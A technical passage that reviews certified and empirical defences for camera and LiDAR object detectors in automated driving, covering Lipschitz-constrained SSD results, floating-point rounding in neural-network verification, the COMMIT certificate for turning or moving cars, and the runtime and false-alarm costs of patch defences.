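SSD's backbone turns the image into feature maps at six scales. Two heads use these maps, one to predict labels and scores and the other to predict box coordinates. Lébé and colleagues made the backbone's convolutions close to orthogonal and replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values. They also replaced most max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each window, with layers that compute the window's l2 norm. Each new layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most one.

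The one remaining max-pooling layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3 because its windows overlap. A single value can be the largest in nine windows, so raising it by 1 can raise nine outputs by 1, a change of √9 = 3 in l2 norm. This triples the bound for everything after the layer. The label head is also constrained, but the box head is not.

A variant called SLipSSD multiplies each convolution's output by a fixed factor, which raises the network's Lipschitz constant and usually its clean accuracy. The table gives AP@0.5 for both versions and for ordinary SSD. The hiding attack comes from TOG, and the last column gives the lowest AP under any attack in the comparison.

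| Dataset | l2 budget | Detector | Clean AP | AP, hiding attack | AP, most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 3.0 | SSD | 78.7% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| VOC | 3.0 | SLipSSD | 65.1% | 19.5% | 7.0% |
| VOC | 3.0 | LipSSD | 56.6% | 37.4% | 16.6% |
| KITTI | 1.0 | SSD | 79.8% | 32.7% | 20.9% |
| KITTI | 1.0 | SLipSSD | 80.0% | 76.3% | 53.8% |
| KITTI | 1.0 | LipSSD | 76.8% | 75.9% | 65.3% |
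| LARD | 1.0 | SSD | 95.1% | 16.0% | 1.6% |
| LARD | 1.0 | SLipSSD | 95.4% | 24.4% | 15.4% |
| LARD | 1.0 | LipSSD | 94.8% | 47.7% | 20.3% |

LipSSD loses 3 points of clean AP on KITTI and 22 on VOC. On KITTI, it keeps most of its accuracy under every attack tried. Lébé and colleagues suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on VOC, which has 20 classes compared with three in their KITTI tests. The orthogonality constraints also prevent LipSSD from starting with a pretrained backbone, which may reduce its clean accuracy.

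The budgets differ more than they appear to because the images differ in size. Spread evenly over a 300 by 300 pixel VOC image, a budget of 3.0 changes each value by about one and a half brightness steps. The KITTI and LARD images measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a budget of 1.0 changes each value by only a seventh of a step. With a budget of 3.0 on KITTI, the hiding attack reduced SSD to 1.6% and LipSSD to 64.9%.

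Developers can trade accuracy for robustness by lowering the "temperature" in the training loss, a factor that multiplies the label scores. At a low temperature, the loss stays high until the correct label outscores the others by a wide margin. Because a Lipschitz-limited network cannot magnify small differences in the image, it can reach that margin only by using large ones, which a small perturbation cannot easily erase. Lower temperatures made SLipSSD more robust, even against an attack on the box coordinates, but less accurate on clean images.

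Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training and compared it with an adversarially trained SSD on VOC, at a budget of 5.0. Clean AP was 61.2% with the constraints and 64.1% without them. Under the mislabelling attack, which neither detector was trained on, SLipSSD scored 53.7% and SSD 38.4%. Under the hiding attack the scores were 34.7% and 33.1%, so the constraints added little against the failure that matters most for a car. SLipSSD scored slightly lower than SSD on the two attacks used in training.

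The same approach worked on a second detector, FCOS. On KITTI, clean AP fell from 78.7% to 74.7%, while AP under the hiding attack rose from 57.5% to 74.0%. On LARD, clean AP fell from 96.5% to 88.8%, while AP under the same attack rose from 5.2% to 82.4%.

Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD. Detection takes no longer, because developers can load the finished weights into ordinary convolutional layers. But LipSSD remains an empirical defence.

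### Why LipSSD comes without a certificate

LipSSD's label head is Lipschitz-constrained, so the margin calculation used for classifiers could in principle certify the label of one candidate box, but certifying the detector's final output would require much more.

Since the box head is unconstrained, the design sets no useful limit on how far an attack can move a box. Lébé and colleagues left the head unconstrained because researchers do not yet know how well Lipschitz networks can learn to predict continuous values. One could measure the head's Lipschitz constant after training and derive a bound on the coordinates, but the training does not keep that constant small.

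Suppression is harder because its output can jump, as in the earlier example where a slight rise in one box's score deleted another box. An arbitrarily small change can have this effect when the two scores are almost equal, so suppression has no finite Lipschitz constant. A proof would have to show either that the order of the scores and each overlap that decides a deletion stay the same, or that an acceptable box survives in every possible order.

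Lipschitz limits cannot yet be applied to many newer detectors because these use self-attention, the central operation in transformers. Self-attention uses the image to calculate how strongly each part of it should influence the others. A perturbation therefore changes both the features and the weights that multiply them, and the two effects can compound. Lébé and colleagues excluded transformer detectors because they consider limiting the Lipschitz constant of self-attention an open problem. They see Lipschitz constraints as a promising route to certified detectors, but nobody appears to have completed such a certificate.

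### Proofs over real numbers and computers that round

Most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the result therefore depends on the precision and order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on a test server and on the computer in a car.

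In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust for certain images, and used floating-point rounding errors to efficiently find inputs that contradicted the verifier. They also constructed networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results. Rounding matters only when an image is very close to the decision boundary, so accidental failures are probably rare. A supplier deliberately passing off an unsafe network as verified would be a more serious concern.

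*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a small tolerance. However, the tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed one.

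In 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and counted it against another tool's proof only if it violated the property exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but doesn't remove the rounding. Ordinary programming errors are also a risk. NeuralSAT, which proved 64 of the YOLO properties, gave 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

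One remedy is to include rounding error in the bounds, as the verifier PyRAT does when it runs on a CPU. PyRAT proved 50 of the 72 YOLO properties, but the machine it ran on also had a GPU, so the rounding guarantee may not cover all of them.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for Lipschitz certificates. A simple correction is to reserve part of the margin for rounding. If rounding can change any score by at most r, the measured margin m may be wrong by 2r on the clean image and by another 2r on the attacked one. The certified radius then shrinks from m / (√2 × K) to

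(m − 4r) / (√2 × K).

With K = 1, m = 0.5 and r = 0.001, it falls only from 0.354 to 0.351. It is harder to prove that a value of r holds for a deep network on the hardware that will run it.

Masking is less vulnerable to rounding errors because its proofs rely on the network giving the same output for two identical images. Rounding matters only if the hardware processes those images differently. For the other methods, Ladner and colleagues aim in the long term to require verifiers to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

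## Certifying camera and LiDAR detectors when objects turn or move

Norm budgets and patches describe someone tampering with an image. In traffic, the input also changes when the car ahead turns or brakes, which alters many pixels and LiDAR points at once. If the car covers a tenth of a colour image of 64 by 87 pixels, and a turn changes each of its pixel values by 0.2, the image changes by about 8 in l2 norm. That is more than 20 times the budget of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certified. A LiDAR sensor outputs a point cloud, a list of 3D coordinates. If 500 points lie on the car and it moves by one metre, the cloud changes by √500, or about 22, in l2 norm.

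A larger perturbation budget would not help. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, point out that a norm ball large enough to contain the new views also contains many images that no movement could produce, so bounds over the whole ball are too loose to prove robustness. Researchers instead define the threat model by the movement, for example every rotation of up to 30 degrees, and call such changes semantic transformations. These changes happen without an attacker when other drivers turn or brake, but the certificate must still hold for the worst angle in the range.

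### Smoothing over the movement

One approach adds random noise to the movement instead of the pixels. To certify a classifier against shifts, it shifts the image by many random amounts and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. This works if shifts add up, so that moving the image by 3 pixels and then by 2 is the same as moving it by 5. The attacker's shift then only moves the centre of the noise, and the usual smoothing argument applies. *TSS* (2020) notes that shifts add up if the method fills the empty edge with a reflection of the image, but not if it fills it with black.

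*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) explains that each rotation of an image interpolates and rounds the pixel values, so two rotations of 5 degrees give a slightly different image from one of 10 degrees. The method has to bound this error separately. Point clouds are easier to certify because rotating coordinates needs no interpolation. *TPC* (2022) reached 84.2% certified accuracy for a point-cloud classifier against rotations of up to 20 degrees about one axis, and 81.3% against rotations of up to 180 degrees.

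Certifying a detector is harder when a car turns in the street. One side of the car disappears from view, while another side and some of the background appear. No simple formula turns the old image into the new one, so the noise has to be added to the pixels and points instead.

### COMMIT: a grid of small certificates

Zijian Huang and colleagues developed *COMMIT*, the first certificate for detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data. It applies median smoothing at many closely spaced angles or distances:

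1. It divides the range of movement into small cells.
2. At one end of each cell, it runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the image and point cloud.
3. It bounds how much the image and the cloud can change within a cell.
4. It uses the percentile lemma to bound the detector's confidence and box coordinates throughout the cell.
5. It returns the worst result from any cell.

The image gets noise of standard deviation σx and the point cloud noise of σp, because pixel values and coordinates have different units. Let Mx be the largest l2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest image on the grid, and Mp the same for the point cloud. At every angle in the range, the median confidence is then at least as high as the lowest value that any grid point has at the percentile

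Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)).

The proof multiplies the LiDAR coordinates by σx/σp. Both inputs then have equally strong noise, so ordinary median smoothing works on them as one long input.

With Mx = 0.15, Mp = 0.20 and both noise levels at 0.25, the two fractions are 0.36 and 0.64, the square root is 1.0, and the percentile is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. If at least 84.1% of the noisy copies at every grid point have confidence above 0.8, the median stays above 0.8 at every angle. In practice the share must be somewhat higher to allow for sampling error.

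The cells have to be small. With 1,000 copies per cell, the method cannot certify anything once the square root exceeds about 2.35, however steady the detector is. Moving the car with 500 LiDAR points by 1 centimetre changes the cloud by 0.22, which is manageable with noise of 0.5. Moving it by 10 centimetres changes the cloud by 2.2, which is too much for that noise level.

Huang and colleagues set the overall confidence to 95% and divide the remaining 5% among the cells. Each scenario may therefore have a 5% risk of a wrong certificate, far more than the 0.001% per bound in the original work on median smoothing. The risk may be higher for box positions, because the published algorithm does not divide each cell's share among the 14 bounds on a box's seven coordinates.

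### Between the grid points

The scene cannot be rendered at every angle, so the method estimates Mx and Mp by comparing the views at the two ends of each cell. This is valid only if no two views inside a cell differ by more than the views at its ends. Huang and colleagues call this the fine partition assumption and say it is hard to prove. They checked it by comparing random pairs of images within intervals of 0.06 degrees or 0.07 metres, and the images at the ends always differed more. But the rotation experiments use wider cells, of 0.1 degrees, and the check did not cover point clouds.

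The assumption would fail if, for example, a thin bright strip crossed a pixel within one cell, so that the pixel was dark at both ends of the cell and bright in between. This is unlikely for images, because turning a 4-metre car by 0.1 degrees moves its ends by only 3.5 millimetres. It is more of a concern for LiDAR, because a beam that grazes the edge of a car can jump to a wall several metres behind it. The theorem also compares clouds point by point, so each cloud must have the same number of points, but a real sensor may receive more or fewer reflections as a car turns.

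Durand and colleagues show how a proof could replace the assumption for images of flat objects, such as traffic signs. For these objects, geometry gives an exact formula for each pixel's value as the camera moves, and so a limit on how fast that value can change. Suppose a pixel has values of 0.20 and 0.22 at two angles 0.1 degrees apart, and its value can change by at most 1 per degree. Between those angles, the value cannot exceed 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.26.

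They passed such bounds to a network verifier, with poor results outside the simplest tasks. On handwritten digits, they certified 76% of images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10. On German traffic signs, they certified none for rotations of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to 1 metre. For a network that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. These results depend on the networks and the verifier as well as the pixel bounds, so the same bounds might do better with a smoothed detector.

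### From coordinate ranges to a 3D box

A 3D box has seven coordinates: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. The 3D IoU compares volumes instead of areas. Because the box can turn, checking only the ends of each coordinate's range could miss the worst case. *COMMIT* instead draws an outline from above around all the positions the predicted box could take. It treats any part of this outline that falls outside the true box as lost overlap.

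This makes the bound loose. Suppose the car is 4 metres long and the predicted box matches it, except that the box's centre may be up to 0.5 metres too far forward or back. The outline extends 0.5 metres beyond each end of the car, so the method counts only 3 metres of overlap and gives an IoU of 3 / (4 + 4 − 3) = 0.60. A real box can stick out at only one end, so the true minimum is 3.5 / 4.5 = 0.78. The method can certify an IoU of 0.5 only if the centre stays within 0.67 metres of its true position, although an error of 1.33 metres would still meet the threshold.

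### Results in simulated scenes

All the images and point clouds came from the CARLA driving simulator. Huang and colleagues placed a car ahead of the sensors at 15 spots in one virtual town and varied its colour, the buildings and the pedestrians. This gave 62 scenarios for each kind of movement, but 32 of them reused four of the 15 spots. The detectors were trained on scenes from the same town, and the images measured only 64 by 87 pixels. No certified detector controlled a car in these experiments, so detection mistakes did not affect what the sensors recorded next.

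The rotation range was 30 degrees in either direction, because changing lanes usually turns a car by less than that. It was divided into 600 cells, with noise of 0.25. The distance range was 10 to 15 metres, divided into 500 cells of 1 centimetre, with noise of 0.5. The main experiments used the same noise level for both sensors in each case, although the theorem allows different levels. All the detectors were accurate below 10 metres, but their performance dropped sharply by 15 metres, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in just over a second.

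In the table, "presence" means the detector finds the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and "position" means the box has a 3D IoU of at least 0.5. The figures are shares of the 62 scenarios. The tested figures give the smoothed detector's worst result over 6,000 angles or 5,000 distances. MVX-Net appears only in the peer-reviewed version of *COMMIT*.

| Detector | Sensors | Movement | Presence, tested | Presence, certified | Position, tested | Position, certified |
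|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | Up to 30° | 80.6% | 75.8% | 3.2% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | Up to 30° | 0% | 0% | 54.8% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | Up to 30° | 50.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | Up to 30° | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | Up to 30° | 93.5% | unclear | 100% | 0% |
| MonoCon | Camera | 10–15 m | 27.4% | 27.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 0% |
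| CLOCs | Both | 10–15 m | 83.9% | 61.3% | 80.6% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 10–15 m | 95.2% | 85.5% | 100% | 0% |

The paper lists 99.71% for MVX-Net's certified presence under rotation. This must be a misprint, because no whole number of the 62 scenarios equals 99.71% and a certified figure cannot exceed the tested one.

A detector can be certain to report a car and still put it in the wrong place. FocalsConv has a certificate of presence in every rotation scenario, but when rotations could reach 15 degrees, its IoU in the tests fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 in every scenario. If the whole error were along the length of a 4-metre car, the box would be 1.3 to 2.2 metres out of place, which is a large error for a planner that has to keep a safe gap.

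MVX-Net's certified results for position changes are equally bad, but no test brought its IoU below 0.5. The loose IoU bound probably explains much of the gap between the certified and tested results. It also helps explain why no detector had a certified IoU much above 0.6 under rotation.

CLOCs is the only detector with certificates of both kinds over the full ranges. Its certification rates under rotation, 50.0% and 53.2%, correspond to 31 and 33 scenarios. The paper does not report how many scenarios had both certificates, so the number could be anywhere from 2 to 31. A planner needs both at once, so the share of scenarios with a usable guarantee may be much lower than either rate.

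The presence results also depend heavily on the confidence threshold. SECOND has no certificates of presence at 0.8, but at 0.5 it has them in 62.9% of the rotation scenarios, close to the 67.7% for CLOCs. The table only partly supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that detectors using both sensors are more robust than those using one. Camera-only MonoCon has more certificates of presence under rotation than CLOCs, and more over the full distance range than FocalsConv.

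Over shorter distance ranges, CLOCs' position was certified in 79.0% of scenarios for 10 to 11 metres and 51.6% for 10 to 12 metres. For FocalsConv, certified presence fell from 54.8% to 4.8% between the same two ranges, although it still passed 96.8% of the tests. When the range extended to 13 metres, FocalsConv failed the presence test in every scenario.

Smoothing improved the detectors' results in some cases and worsened them in others. Without smoothing, CLOCs passed the presence test in every scenario for rotations of up to 20 degrees, but in only 3.2% of scenarios for rotations of up to 30 degrees. With smoothing, it passed in 50.0% of scenarios for both ranges. Doubling the noise raised CLOCs' certified presence at 30 degrees from 50.0% to 79.0%.

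Testing 6,000 angles is already unlikely to miss a failure, so the certificate adds only modest assurance for a single kind of movement. It would be more valuable for combined movements, which are harder to test densely, but certifying them also takes a larger grid. When a car changes lanes while braking, both its angle and its distance change, and covering both ranges at the same resolution would take 300,000 cells and 300 million forward passes per scenario. The certificates also assume that everything else stays the same, including the car model, the lighting and the background, and they cover only the car ahead. Huang and colleagues suggest extending them to several objects by matching boxes as Chiang and colleagues did.

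A car could not compute such a certificate on the road. It would need images and point clouds of the same scene at hundreds of other angles, which only a simulator or a staged recording can provide. Huang and colleagues therefore present certification as a check before deployment.

### Other certificates for point clouds and combined sensors

Earlier work on point clouds certified classifiers. *PointGuard* (2021) classifies many small random subsets of the points and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee holds when an attacker moves, adds or deletes a limited number of points. If 1% of the points are malicious, a random subset of 16 contains none of them about 85% of the time, so most votes are unaffected. Bound propagation has handled only very small inputs. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) includes tests on networks that take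 as few as 16 points.

The most recent point-cloud certificate appears to be FreqCert, from Zhou, Wang and Chen's *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025). It groups points by their role in the object's overall shape and takes a vote over the groups. Its guarantee covers small movements of every point, but again only for classifiers. Zhou, Wang and Chen argue that randomized smoothing does not suit point clouds because it needs a fixed number of inputs and because small movements can change how the software samples or filters the points. The first objection applies to COMMIT, but the second is weaker because the smoothing proof holds for any function, including one that filters its input.

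*MMCert* (2024) extends the idea of random subsets to models with several kinds of input, using subsets of elements such as pixels and 3D points. Its guarantee holds only if the attacker changes a limited number of elements in each input, so it could cover a few false LiDAR points but not a turning car, which changes too many.

Certifying each sensor separately would not be enough. Suppose a system reports a car if either its camera network or its LiDAR network finds one. An attack on one sensor then fails, but an attack on both can hide the car. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate smoothing certificates do not in general combine into a joint one. COMMIT avoids this problem because its bound includes the changes to both inputs. Delattre and colleagues developed their joint certificate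 for images combined with text and did not apply it to driving.

No certificate for a LiDAR or camera-LiDAR detector appears to have followed COMMIT by late 2026. Recent work on combined sensors relies on tests instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs against eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. Even moderate camera disturbances severely reduced accuracy, while radar disturbances did less damage, so a second sensor did not by itself make the systems robust.

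## Computing time and false alarms in a moving car

A certificate can take hours to compute without delaying a car's detector if researchers compute it in advance. But the defence itself has to run while the car is driving, and until it finishes processing a frame, the car relies on information from earlier frames. Defences that raise alarms have another drawback, because some alarms occur when there is no attack.

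### Running a defence and certifying it

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker need an object's true box and an assumed patch size only for certification. ObjectSeeker can check every patch position with little extra computation, because it can reuse the detector's results on the 120 masked copies for every position.

The difference is larger for PatchCleanser, the masking defence for classifiers. It takes 36 forward passes when all the masked copies agree, but 666 to certify an image. An attacker can also slow it down with a patch that makes the copies disagree, which triggers a second round of masking.

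Formal verification leaves the network unchanged, so the car still runs it in one pass per frame. The proofs cover only the test images, and proving anything about a new frame while the car is driving would take too long. Even for the tiny YOLO network in the verification competition, α,β-CROWN usually took about 2.2 seconds per proof.

With median smoothing, the car could compute part of the certificate itself, because the noisy copies that give the median also give the percentiles that bound it. The lemma works in both directions, so the percentiles of an attacked frame also bound the median of the clean frame. Only the check against the true box needs a label. This makes the certificate the easiest to obtain on the road among the detector defences, although median smoothing is also the slowest of them to run.

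### From forward passes to metres

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second. The table assumes that one forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and that the passes run one after another.

| Defence | Passes per frame | Time | Distance travelled | Also needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 ms | 0.13 m | – |
| LipSSD | 1 | 10 ms | 0.13 m | No certificate exists yet |
| DetectorGuard | about 2 | 20 ms | 0.27 m | True box, patch size |
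| ObjectSeeker, 10 lines each way | 41 | 0.41 s | 5.5 m | True box, patch size |
| ObjectSeeker, 30 lines each way | 121 | 1.2 s | 16 m | True box, patch size |
| COMMIT, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 10 s | 134 m | Views at hundreds of angles or distances |
| Median smoothing | 2,000 | 20 s | 268 m | True box, for the IoU only |

A camera that delivers ten frames a second leaves time for ten passes per frame. DetectorGuard fits within that limit. To keep up, ObjectSeeker at its default setting would need about 12 times as much computing power, and median smoothing 200 times as much.

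If ObjectSeeker instead processes one frame at a time and skips those in between, it cannot detect a pedestrian who appears just after it starts on a frame until it processes the next one. In the worst case, the masked boxes arrive 2.4 seconds after the pedestrian appears, and the car has travelled 32 metres in that time.

This delay need not affect every object. ObjectSeeker never deletes a base box, so a car could act on the base boxes after a single pass and add the masked boxes later. Only objects that the patch hid from the ordinary detector would then be detected late, but these are the objects the defence is meant to find.

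### How few noisy copies would do

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness in Automated Driving Perception*, compare certified defences for images and point clouds by clean accuracy, certified accuracy and computing overhead. They conclude that randomized smoothing balances certified accuracy against overhead and scales to large datasets with a clean-accuracy loss of at most 12%. The detector results are less favourable, since median smoothing reduced YOLOv3's clean AP by a third. Yin and colleagues also recommend research on reducing the number of samples.

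Median smoothing needs a minimum number of copies. At the budget of 0.36, the method needs an upper bound on the 92.5th percentile, and the loosest bound a sample can provide is its highest value. This bound fails if all n copies fall below the true percentile, which happens with probability 0.925ⁿ. Keeping that risk to 0.001% requires at least 148 copies, which in the example take 1.5 seconds to process, while the car travels 20 metres. With only 148 copies, the certified range would stretch from the lowest value to the highest, and one copy without the box would void the certificate.

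Accepting a 0.1% risk of error per bound would reduce the minimum to 89 copies, or 12 metres. But at ten frames a second, with one bound per frame, a bound could be wrong about every 100 seconds in the worst case. Reducing the minimum much further would require a different kind of bound, such as one that uses more information about the detector.

### Measured runtimes

DetectorGuard has the lowest measured overhead of the certified patch defences for detectors. On KITTI images, Xiang and Mittal measured 55.8 ms for YOLOv4, 44.6 ms for the second network and 0.4 ms for comparing their outputs. On one GPU the total is 100.8 ms, and a car at 30 mph travels 0.6 metres in the extra 45 ms. With two GPUs the networks can run in parallel, which reduces the total to 56.2 ms.

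Xiang and colleagues plotted certified recall against computation for both defences. DetectorGuard certified more objects when limited to less than about 20 times the computation of the undefended detector. Above that, ObjectSeeker certified more, eventually by a wide margin. In the example, 20 passes take 0.2 seconds. A car that has to process every frame of a ten-frame-a-second camera on one GPU has only 0.1 seconds per frame, so it would be in the range where DetectorGuard certifies more.

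ObjectSeeker's masked copies do not depend on each other, so several GPUs can share them. Xiang and colleagues timed it on VOC images with Nvidia RTX A4000 workstation cards, using 10 lines in each direction instead of the default 30:

| Image size | GPUs | Time per image | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 pixels | 1 | 770.6 ms | 10.3 m |
| 1,280 pixels | 8 | 117.4 ms | 1.6 m |
| 640 pixels | 8 | 39.6 ms | 0.5 m |

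Using eight GPUs made the defence 6.6 times faster, and halving the image size made it another three times faster. The paper reports a resulting latency of 40 ms, or 25 frames per second. If time grows in proportion to the number of passes, the default setting would take about 2.3 seconds on one GPU at the larger image size and about 0.12 seconds in the fastest configuration. The 40 ms latency therefore applies to a different setting from the certified recall in the main results.

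The faster configuration seems to lose little robustness, at least in the case reported. Reducing the images from 1,280 to 640 pixels lowered certified recall from 58.8% to 58.4%, but reducing them to 320 pixels lowered it to 41.2%. These figures are probably for patches far from the object, because certified recall at the default setting was 58.9% for those patches and only 18.0% for patches over the object.

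Using fewer lines should matter more when the patch is on the object. In the earlier example, with a patch in the middle of a pedestrian, the best default mask left the lowest 64 rows of the box visible. With 10 lines in each direction, the lines are 59 pixels apart and the best mask leaves only 46 rows, or 23% of the pedestrian. Some detectors will still recognise the legs, but ObjectSeeker's margin is smallest with the patch in this position.

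### Hardware and cameras in a real car

Eight workstation cards are a lot to put in a car, since each can draw up to 140 watts. In *CF-DETR*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested DINO, a transformer-based detector, on KITTI images using an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a chip for embedded systems. One pass took 129 ms when DINO divided the image into 795 pieces and 226 ms when it used 11,394. The coarser division was nearly as accurate for large objects but roughly 30% worse for small ones.

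Running ObjectSeeker's 121 passes at those speeds would take 16 to 27 seconds, during which the car would travel 209 to 366 metres. DINO is a heavy model, and a small YOLO detector would run much faster on the same chip. Still, the measurement shows that even an undefended detector can take longer than the 100 ms between frames.

Automated cars also typically run a detector for each of several cameras. If eight GPUs need 40 ms for one image, they need about 240 ms for six, and the car travels 3.2 metres before the last result arrives. Shin and colleagues manage the cameras' competition for computing time by splitting each detection task in two. A quick coarse pass is guaranteed to finish by a deadline, and a finer pass over uncertain regions runs if there is time. ObjectSeeker would suit a similar split, with the base boxes as the guaranteed part, but the certificate would then depend on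 the optional part finishing.

There is no agreed limit on how much delay a defence may add. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues put the overhead of high-performance patch defences at 10 to 100 times the undefended computation, and asked industry to help establish how much is tolerable. In *Defenses against Evasion Attacks in the Eyes of Automotive Industry* (2025), Wainakh, Schwalbe and colleagues found that earlier surveys had not connected defences to defined industry requirements. They derived requirements from existing standards and compared 78 defences against those requirements.

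### Running the expensive detector only when needed

The DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker papers both suggest defending only some of the frames. At 30 mph, a car that checks one frame in ten at ten frames a second travels 13.4 metres between checks, and the nine frames in between have no guarantee. Xiang and Mittal say that defending fewer frames would also reduce the number of false alarms.

In *ARES*, Park, Baek and Lee (2025) describe a system that normally runs a fast detector with little protection and switches to a slow, certifiably robust one when it detects an attack. The slow detector is probably ObjectSeeker or something close to it, since they describe such detection as "patch-agnostic". The idea comes from mixed-criticality systems, in which tasks of different importance share a processor and an emergency changes which tasks have priority. A transition manager handles the tasks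 already under way when the switch happens.

*ARES* reports up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as its baseline. It also includes a schedulability analysis, which can prove, before the system runs, that every task will meet its deadline. In tests on randomly generated sets of tasks, the share of sets that passed this analysis rose by between 40.8% and 62.9%.

That proof covers timing and doesn't establish that the car will detect the pedestrian. If a patch hides the pedestrian without setting off the alarm, the system stays in fast mode and the slow detector never runs, so its certificate is irrelevant. The guarantee holds only if every patch in the threat model either triggers the switch or leaves the pedestrian visible to the fast detector, and testing the alarm isn't enough to ensure this.

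DetectorGuard could serve as a certified trigger, since its guarantee is this kind of either-or statement. If its alarm made ObjectSeeker process the same frame, an object would be safe when both defences certified it. The combination could therefore certify no more objects than DetectorGuard does alone. On KITTI with YOLOR, DetectorGuard certifies 0.7% of objects against patches over the object, compared with 10.3% if ObjectSeeker runs on every frame.

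DetectorGuard needs two passes per frame. If the 120 masked copies were run only after an alarm, and false alarms occurred on 5.2% of frames, the average would be about eight passes per frame instead of 121. But each frame with an alarm would still take 1.2 seconds. An attacker could keep the system that slow by putting up a poster that sets off the alarm, so the system has to be safe at that speed.

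*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents ACES, a classifier that chooses for each image whether to use a smoothed model, and the choice has its own certificate. The aim was to recover clean accuracy, not to save time. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) warns that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. A car with a certified detector behind an uncertified alarm would be a good example.

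### Sharing work between masked copies

A defence can also save time by not rerunning the whole network for every mask. *PatchCURE* (2023) does this for classifiers by splitting the network in two. Each feature in the early layers depends on only a small part of the image, as in DetectorGuard's second network, so the defence can mask features instead of pixels. Only the later layers then have to run once per mask.

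If the early layers run once and account for three quarters of the computation, and the later layers run once for each of 36 masks, the defence needs the computation of 0.75 + 36 × 0.25 = 9.75 full passes instead of 36. Moving the split further back saves more time, but forces more of the network to work with small parts of the image, which lowers accuracy. Defences built on such small regions reach around 50% to 70% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with over 80% for undefended models, according to the survey by Xiang and colleagues. *PatchCURE* lets developers choose intermediate designs that trade speed against clean accuracy and certified robustness.

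DetectorGuard uses a related shortcut. It computes its features once and repeats only a classification step that takes little compute for each window, so its overhead is low. The shortcut is harder to apply to ObjectSeeker, whose proof works with any detector because it masks the image before the detector runs. Masking features instead would require a detector whose early layers process small regions, and nobody appears to have built one for this purpose.

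### How often false alarms occur

DetectorGuard's false alarm rate is the share of clean images on which it raises an alarm. The table gives the rates from both papers, at confidence thresholds where the detector finds 80% of the objects on VOC and KITTI and 60% on COCO. The "perfect" detector is a hypothetical flawless detector described by Xiang and Mittal.

| Detector | Source | VOC | COCO | KITTI |
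|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR | Xiang and colleagues | 5.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Swin | Xiang and colleagues | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| YOLOv4 | Xiang and Mittal | 4.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Xiang and Mittal | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Perfect | Xiang and Mittal | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5.2% means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The 0.2% rate on KITTI, the driving dataset, means one every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour from a single camera. In a moving car, false alarms would probably come in clusters, because successive frames look alike and whatever causes the second network to err in one frame is likely to do so in the next.

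Most of the false alarms on VOC probably pointed to real objects that YOLOv4 had missed, since replacing YOLOv4 with the perfect detector removes more than three quarters of them. These alarms count as false because there was no attack, but they might still help a driver. On KITTI, the perfect detector hardly lowers the alarm rate, which suggests that most alarms there come from background that the second network misclassifies as an object.

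The false-alarm rate also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. Raising the threshold removes boxes, which leaves more marks on the objectness map unexplained and causes more alarms.

Clean AP can hide false alarms if researchers don't count them as errors. When an image triggers a false alarm, Xiang and Mittal count every object in it as missed, so their small loss of AP includes false alarms. The 2023 survey notes that evaluations of three other patch defences, two for classification and one for segmentation, did not count false alarms as errors, and calls their clean results flawed.

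### What a car can do without an answer

When DetectorGuard raises an alarm, it outputs no boxes for that frame. Xiang and Mittal suggest that the car could hand control back to the driver. If the driver needs three seconds to take over, the car travels 40 metres in that time and still needs some way to steer and brake. Handing over every 50 seconds would defeat the purpose of automation, and a driverless taxi has no driver to take over.

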